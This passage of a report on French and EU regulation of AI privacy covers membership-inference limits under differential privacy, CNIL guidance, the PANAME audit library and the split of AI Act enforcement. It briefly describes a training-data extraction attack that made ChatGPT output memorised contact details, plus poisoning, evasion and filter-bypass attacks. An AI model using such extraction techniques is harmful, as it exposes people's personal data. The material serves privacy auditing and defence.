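A is the training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible results. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the stronger the protection; δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Now let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to conclude that a certain record was in the dataset. If D contains the record and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the attack's true positive rate and the one on the right is its false positive rate. Therefore:

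TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate can be at most about 2.7%, since e is about 2.72. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attacker who wrongly picks out 10 non-members can expect to identify no more than 27 members. These values are illustrative, not a CNIL threshold. With ε = 5, the same formula gives a limit of 148%, which places no restriction on the true positive rate. A developer's statement that it uses differential privacy is therefore of little use without the value of ε.

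The formula can also be used to calculate a minimum ε from the results of an attack. If δ is 0 and an attack reliably achieves a true positive rate of 10% with a false positive rate of 1%, then ε must be at least 2.3, and a developer that claimed ε = 1 was wrong. Such tests can only disprove a developer's claim. Bellet and his colleagues have developed a cryptographic method that lets an auditor verify private training without seeing the model or the data, but it was practical only for models with up to about 10,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

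Neither the CNIL's sheet nor the EDPB's opinion sets a numerical threshold for an "insignificant" likelihood. The sheet recommends "acceptable levels" of differential privacy without giving a value for ε, and the number of parameters it treats as a sign of high risk depends on the context. A single threshold would be hard to defend, because the result of a test depends on the attack, the data and who has access to the model. But without one, two developers could get the same test results and reach opposite conclusions, and neither could be sure that the CNIL would agree.

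### How reliable are the tests for large language models?

Bellet considers membership inference the best general-purpose test because the attacker has to discover only whether a record was in the training set. If no attack can do even that, more ambitious attacks must fail too. But this conclusion holds only if every possible membership inference attack fails. A developer can run only the known ones, and Bellet warns that stronger ones could exist. The EDPB likewise accepts a successful defence only as evidence of resistance to the attacks that the developer tried.

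In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), which the EDPB cites, Nasr and colleagues found that existing methods extracted very little training data from ChatGPT. They then asked it to repeat a single word forever. After a while it produced other text, some of it copied from its training data and including people's contact details. An auditor who used only the older methods would have badly underestimated the risk.

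False positives are also a problem. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), another paper on the EDPB's list, explains why their rate is hard to measure properly. A tester would need to know how the attack performs on the same model trained without the text in question, and outsiders almost never have such a model. If they use newer texts for comparison instead, the attack may only be detecting differences in date or style.

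Palabre can test its model better than an outside auditor can, because before training it can set aside a random sample of posts from the same forums and later compare the model's behaviour on these with its behaviour on the posts it used. Even so, a failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Recovering somebody's address would more or less settle that the model contains personal data, but if the testers recover nothing, Palabre still has to argue that they tried hard enough.

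### Systems built on a model that is not anonymous

If the testers do recover addresses, Palabre can still keep the model on its own servers and offer the public only a chatbot. The CNIL accepts that the use of such a system may fall outside the GDPR if its protections make the likelihood of re-identification insignificant. The model itself remains subject to the GDPR, and so does supplying it to another company that plans to build a protected system around it.

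The CNIL asks for strong evidence, which must always include attack tests when the model is part of a chatbot. For a model on its own, these tests are necessary in most cases. Palabre has to show that no user, even a malicious one, can reach the model directly or reconstruct it from the chatbot's answers by reasonably likely means. It can restrict access, alter the model's outputs, and keep logs to detect attacks, but it must take into account known ways to bypass output filters. Terms of use that forbid extraction can supplement these measures but not replace them. The CNIL also recommends giving customers enough documentation to check Palabre's claim, because they would be processing personal data if it were wrong.

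This solution is not available for a model that Palabre publishes for download, since anyone could run it without the filters.

A conclusion that was right at first may become wrong when someone discovers a new attack. The CNIL therefore advises developers to repeat the analysis regularly and give users a way to report leaks. According to the EDPB's draft guidelines, AI agents are likely to make re-identification cheaper and faster. If someone extracts personal data, the developer must assess whether this is a data breach. It has 72 hours to notify the CNIL of a breach that puts people at risk, and must tell those people if the risk is high. A developer that did a sufficient analysis, documented it and reacted properly may escape liability if the attack was unforeseeable. In serious cases, the CNIL can still require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

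The CNIL has promised another sheet on the duties that come with a non-anonymous model. BABL AI's *CNIL Finalizes New AI Recommendations*, a blog post from an auditing company, reported that a consultation was due in late 2025, but the 5 January 2026 version of the existing sheet on models still describes the new one as forthcoming. Developers know they need a legal basis and must inform people, respect their rights and secure the model, but it is much less clear how they should do this once thousands of people have downloaded it.

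### PANAME

A small company would struggle to run these tests with what researchers have published. The methods are scattered across many papers, the code is often written only for experiments, and there is no standard way to write the tests. PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) is meant to solve this with a software library, at least partly open source, that makes some of the tests cheaper and easier to run.

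The CNIL and its partners launched the 18-month project on 26 June 2025. The CNIL steers it and provides the legal framework. PEReN does most of the software development, ANSSI contributes its knowledge of cyberattacks, and IPoP, a privacy research project led by Inria, is in charge of the science.

In early 2026 the partners looked for volunteers to try the library. The CNIL's call gives two sets of dates, 26 February to 28 March and 10 March to 9 April. The call was open to public and private organisations established in the EU, which would test their own models without payment. The partners scheduled a workshop for 13 April, followed by a first round of tests for all suitable applicants and possibly a second, more thorough round with the most active ones. Applicants had to describe their data, their models and the attacks they had in mind. The form also had questions about whether they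 could supply shadow models and what might prevent them, such as a lack of computing power. Limited computing power could be a serious obstacle for a large language model, because each shadow model requires additional training.

The tests can themselves involve personal data, since a successful test may recover such data. The partners treat the trials as scientific research, which makes the data easier to reuse. But participants must work in a secure environment and may not use the results to make decisions about individuals.

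The partners planned to publish the library in autumn 2026. By early December, with the 18 months almost over, there was no sign of a public release or test results. Until the library is available, it is impossible to know which attacks it covers or how well it handles large models.

Three of INESIA's four founding members take part in PANAME. PEReN and ANSSI are partners, Inria participates through IPoP, and LNE is not involved. However, neither the launch announcement nor the call for testers mentions INESIA. Both describe the project as a partnership between the CNIL and the individual bodies, so they give no basis for calling PANAME an INESIA project.

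### Tracing the descendants of open models

If testers find that an openly published model has memorised someone's data, the CNIL's Genmod tool can help them find models derived from it that may contain the same data. These can include retrained, merged and quantised models. Quantised models store their parameters less precisely, so they need fewer computing resources to run. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025) describes the CNIL's work on tracing the links between models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models.

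Genmod, released in November 2025, also shows a model's ancestors. In the update of 26 August 2026, the CNIL added an English version and automated the weekly data refresh. Searching a model's entire family tree now takes about 20 seconds on average.

Genmod uses public information from Hugging Face, so it can't trace a modified copy that a company has kept private. It also doesn't test for memorisation. A descendant may have lost data that its parent model memorised, or may have memorised new data during later training, so someone still has to test each model.

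## Who evaluates AI in France, and who can enforce the rules?

An evaluator can discover that an AI system leaks personal data, but only an authority with legal powers can order the company to fix the leak. In France, different bodies mostly do these two jobs. INESIA's members evaluate AI, while the CNIL enforces the GDPR and is due to share enforcement of the AI Act with more than a dozen other authorities.

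Suppose a company in Lyon sells a recruitment tool called Miroir. The tool scores candidates' enthusiasm and irritation from their faces and voices in video interviews. It also has a chatbot for recruiters, which the company built by fine-tuning an American developer's general-purpose model on old job applications. The chatbot occasionally gives a recruiter the CV of someone who applied to a different employer.

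### What INESIA and its members evaluate

INESIA grew out of existing cooperation. Fabien Le Voyer and Karteek Alahari explain in Inria's interview *On the importance of a national AI strategy* that Inria already had bilateral agreements with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI for several years, and that the four had been working on AI evaluation for more than a year before the launch. PEReN, for example, works with Inria's RegalIA project on digital regulation. INESIA was meant to give them a common strategy.

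LNE brings the most testing experience. It reports that, by the time INESIA was launched, it had specialised in measuring AI for over 15 years and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. It would be well suited to checking whether Miroir gives the same candidate the same score in different lighting, or scores people with certain accents less accurately, but a good result would not make the tool legal.

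ANSSI would be more interested in attackers. Its definition of AI cybersecurity excludes unreliable answers and hallucinations unless they indirectly affect security. It classes them as safety problems, in which there is no attacker. An outsider who extracts CVs from Miroir with carefully designed questions is clearly a matter for ANSSI, but a recruiter who receives one by accident may not be. The GDPR covers both cases, because accidental disclosure of personal data is also a breach.

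According to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026), ANSSI receives many requests to assess products that contain AI, and in August 2026 it invited tenders for a second opinion on how it plans to carry out future evaluations. An outside review is sensible, but it suggests that the agency had not yet settled its method.

INESIA and its counterparts in the international network of AI safety institutes can compare their methods and results through joint exercises. This is useful because two laboratories can easily get different results from the same model. But a bad result in an exercise creates no legal duty for the developer.

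Boursorama described INESIA's first publications, from December 2026, as part of a French attempt to gain influence in AI safety, although France is far behind the United States and China in building models. Privacy does not appear by name in INESIA's three missions. Tests for leaks of personal data could fit under any of them, but PANAME is still the clearest French work on such tests.

Inria has more money for the underlying research, and in September 2026 it launched a €13.5 million programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) describes the programme as part of Inria's role as a national agency for digital research programmes and of France 2030, the investment plan that also supports INESIA. INESIA will probably use the results, given the programme's subject, its funding and Inria's membership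 of INESIA. But the programme is Inria's, so the €13.5 million should not be counted as INESIA's budget.

### How the government plans to divide the AI Act

The AI Act requires each member state to name market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether AI systems comply and can act against those that don't. In a 2022 study, two years before the EU adopted the final regulation, the Conseil d'État recommended giving the CNIL the leading role. It argued that this would require thoroughly transforming the CNIL, which would have to promote innovation and better public services as well as protect people's rights.

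In September 2025 the government proposed to divide the work among existing authorities instead. The table shows some of the main areas.

| Area | Authority under the government's scheme |
|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education (banned) | CNIL |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping (banned) | CNIL |
| Social scoring (banned) | DGCCRF and CNIL |
| Manipulative techniques and exploiting people's vulnerabilities (banned) | DGCCRF and Arcom, the media regulator |
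| Recruitment and management of workers (high-risk) | CNIL |
| Education (high-risk) | CNIL |
| Vocational training (high-risk) | DGCCRF |
| Financial services from financial institutions (high-risk) | ACPR, the banking and insurance supervisor |
| Critical infrastructure (high-risk) | Defence and security officials in the economy and ecology ministries |
| AI used by the courts (high-risk) | Conseil d'État, Cour de cassation and Cour des comptes |
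| Medical devices (high-risk) | ANSM, the medicines agency |

The CNIL would still have a large role. Of the eight banned practices in the scheme, it would supervise five alone and one jointly. It would also supervise most of the sensitive high-risk uses, including biometrics, policing and border control. The government had little choice about policing and border control, because the EU's AI Act reserves their supervision for data protection authorities or bodies with equivalent independence.

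A November 2026 report from CIANum, an advisory council on AI and digital affairs, covers toys that contain AI, emotional attachment to chatbots, and flattery by chatbots. If a chatbot or toy exploited a child's vulnerability in a way that the AI Act bans, the DGCCRF and Arcom would be responsible for enforcing the ban, though the CNIL could still examine what the product does with the child's data.

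Two parts of the economy ministry would coordinate the authorities. The DGCCRF would be the single point of contact and handle day-to-day coordination. The DGE would deal with strategy and represent France on the European AI Board, where member states discuss how to apply the regulation. PEReN and ANSSI would provide a shared pool of technical skills, so that each authority would not have to recruit its own specialists. This is the scheme's main link between evaluation and enforcement, and it depends on two of INESIA's members rather than on INESIA itself.

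### What applies now

The government made the scheme conditional on Parliament passing a bill. It is unclear whether Parliament has passed it, so the scheme is best treated as a plan. The government published the scheme after the EU's deadline for naming the authorities, which was 2 August 2025.

The regulation itself applies in stages, and the EU's recent amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

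- Since 2 February 2025, the bans have applied, including the ban on inferring emotions at work.
- Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had duties such as documenting their models.
- Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties.
- From 2 December 2027, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment will apply. The original date was 2 August 2026.
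- From 2 August 2028, the rules will cover high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

The European Commission oversees general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can request information from a developer, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No French authority has these powers under the AI Act, even over a French developer such as Mistral. The CNIL can still apply the GDPR to Mistral's use of personal data.

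Other European bodies test models without being able to regulate them. Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reported in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was evaluating the cyber risks of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September after getting late access to them. INESIA could face similar delays with American models, as it has no known power to demand access.

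### What would happen to Miroir

The CNIL could act on the leaked CVs immediately under the GDPR, but it would first have to establish who was responsible for each use of the data. The employers are controllers for their own recruitment. The Lyon company is probably the controller for training the chatbot, if it decided by itself to reuse old applications. The CNIL could inspect the company, order it to stop the leak and fine it. It would not need the AI Act or an INESIA evaluation, though a reproducible test would help to prove that the CVs came from the model.

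The emotion scores are illegal under the AI Act, which makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace and limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices. If Miroir judged enthusiasm from cover letters, the ban would not apply. The tool would still be a high-risk system, but most of the duties for such systems will not start until December 2027.

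Once France has given the CNIL the necessary powers, the CNIL could order the company to withdraw the emotion feature. Until then, it can use the GDPR. It would have a good argument, because legitimate interest requires the interest to be lawful, and a company can hardly claim a lawful interest in processing that another EU law prohibits.

A start-up can face a higher maximum fine under the GDPR than under the AI Act. For banned practices, the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but for small companies the limit is the lower of the two. If the Lyon company had a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €140,000. The GDPR has no such rule, so its limit of €20 million would apply to the most serious breaches. Both laws require authorities to keep fines proportionate, and the CNIL would not fine a company of this size anything like €20 million.

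As the point of contact, the DGCCRF could receive a complaint about Miroir and pass it to the CNIL. The DGE might discuss the scope of the ban with other member states, but it would not handle the case. PEReN and ANSSI could help the CNIL test the tool. INESIA could publish research on emotion recognition that might persuade employers not to buy Miroir, but it could not make the company do anything.

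The AI Office would probably have no reason to get involved, because the leaked CVs came from the Lyon company's fine-tuning, not from the American model. It would have a reason if the American developer had failed to give the Lyon company the documentation it needed to build a compliant product, because the AI Office enforces that duty.

### The Uber decision

A case from August 2026 shows how enforcement works when a company is based in another member state. The Dutch data protection authority, in cooperation with the CNIL, fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about individual drivers, according to the CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*.

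The case started in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The association added to its complaint in 2021. The complaint concerned the information Uber gave drivers, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform temporarily or permanently. Uber's European company is in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority took the lead under the GDPR's rules for cross-border cases. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million.

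The GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. Disconnecting a driver from a platform stops them from earning money through it. A company whose algorithm detected fraud correctly 99% of the time could still break the rule if nobody with real authority reviewed the decision to disconnect. Accuracy tests can't show whether that review happened, so investigators have to look at how the company works, including who saw the algorithm's recommendation and how often they overruled it.

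The same would be true of Miroir if employers let it reject candidates without any human review. If its maker were in Amsterdam instead of Lyon, French candidates could still complain to the CNIL, but the Dutch authority would normally lead the case.

The Uber fine is more than three times the total of all the fines the CNIL imposed from 2022 to 2024, and it shows how heavily data protection authorities can penalize a large company. But it came six years after the original complaint, a long time for a driver who has lost their income. Evaluation can be much faster, and an evaluator can examine a system before it has harmed anyone.

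### Cooperation on security

The best documented cooperation between the CNIL and all of INESIA's founding members is still their joint paper on the cyber risks of AI, ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025). AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, also contributed, and foreign agencies including Germany's BSI and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security co-signed the English version. ANSSI says it led the work and that the group consulted public and private organisations with experience of AI before presenting the paper at a scientific conference of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris.

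The analysis covers three main types of attack. Poisoning alters a model's training data or parameters, evasion alters an input so that the model produces a wrong output, and extraction recovers confidential information such as training data. The interests of ANSSI and the CNIL overlap most on extraction. An attacker who obtains CVs from Miroir has exploited a security weakness and caused a personal data breach, so the same test could serve both bodies. However, the paper is advice and does not commit ANSSI and the CNIL to joint inspections.

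ANSSI also organised a cyber crisis exercise around the Paris AI summit. Its *Exercice de crise cyber du Sommet de l'IA* (2025) gives the lessons and offers a kit, in English, that any organisation can use to run the exercise with its own staff. A company like Miroir's maker could use it to find out, at little cost, whether its engineers and lawyers know whom to call if CVs leak.

### One authority or many?

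One argument for the full AI authority that Institut Montaigne wanted is that few people can test a large model properly, and more than 15 regulators cannot all hire them. A single authority could also issue an order after a failed test without having to persuade another body to act.

It would be simpler for companies too. Under the government's scheme, a developer that sold the same admissions software to a university and to an adult training centre would answer to the CNIL for the first customer and the DGCCRF for the second. The two might interpret the same rule differently. As the point of contact, the DGCCRF would help the developer find the right office, but that role would not by itself settle a disagreement between the two authorities.

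The DGCCRF and the DGE also belong to a ministry that wants the French AI industry to grow, which raises a question about their independence. The AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to act independently and impartially, but that would be easier to believe of a separate authority with a protected budget. The CNIL already has this kind of independence, which is a good reason to put it in charge of the AI uses that most affect people's rights.

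Supporters of dispersed powers can answer that most AI problems are also problems of a particular sector. ANSM knows how a faulty medical device harms patients, and ACPR knows how banks assess borrowers. A new authority would need years to learn this, or would have to ask the existing regulators. Its powers would also be limited, because the AI Office would still oversee general-purpose models and the GDPR would still require an independent data protection authority. The new authority and the CNIL could therefore both claim jurisdiction over cases like Miroir's.

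Making the CNIL the single authority, roughly as the Conseil d'État suggested, would avoid that overlap. But the CNIL's roughly 300 staff already have a heavy workload, and they know little about lifts or pressure equipment, which the AI Act also covers when they contain AI.

Merging INESIA's work with enforcement would also have a drawback, because a company may be more willing to show an unfinished model to a laboratory that cannot fine it. But a company with something to hide can refuse a voluntary test, and only a regulator can then require one.

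Ariane is the state's new authority for its own AI and digital systems. According to Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems*, it takes over from Dinum, the state's digital directorate, and will shape how public institutions use AI. Ariane might set rules for a ministry that wanted to buy Miroir, but it would not supervise the company that sells it.

On balance, it seems better for France to have separate authorities make decisions and share technical staff, mainly because much of this division already follows from EU law. But the arrangement will work only if PEReN and ANSSI have enough people to help when an authority asks. ANSSI already has many requests to assess AI products, and the scheme would add requests from regulators.
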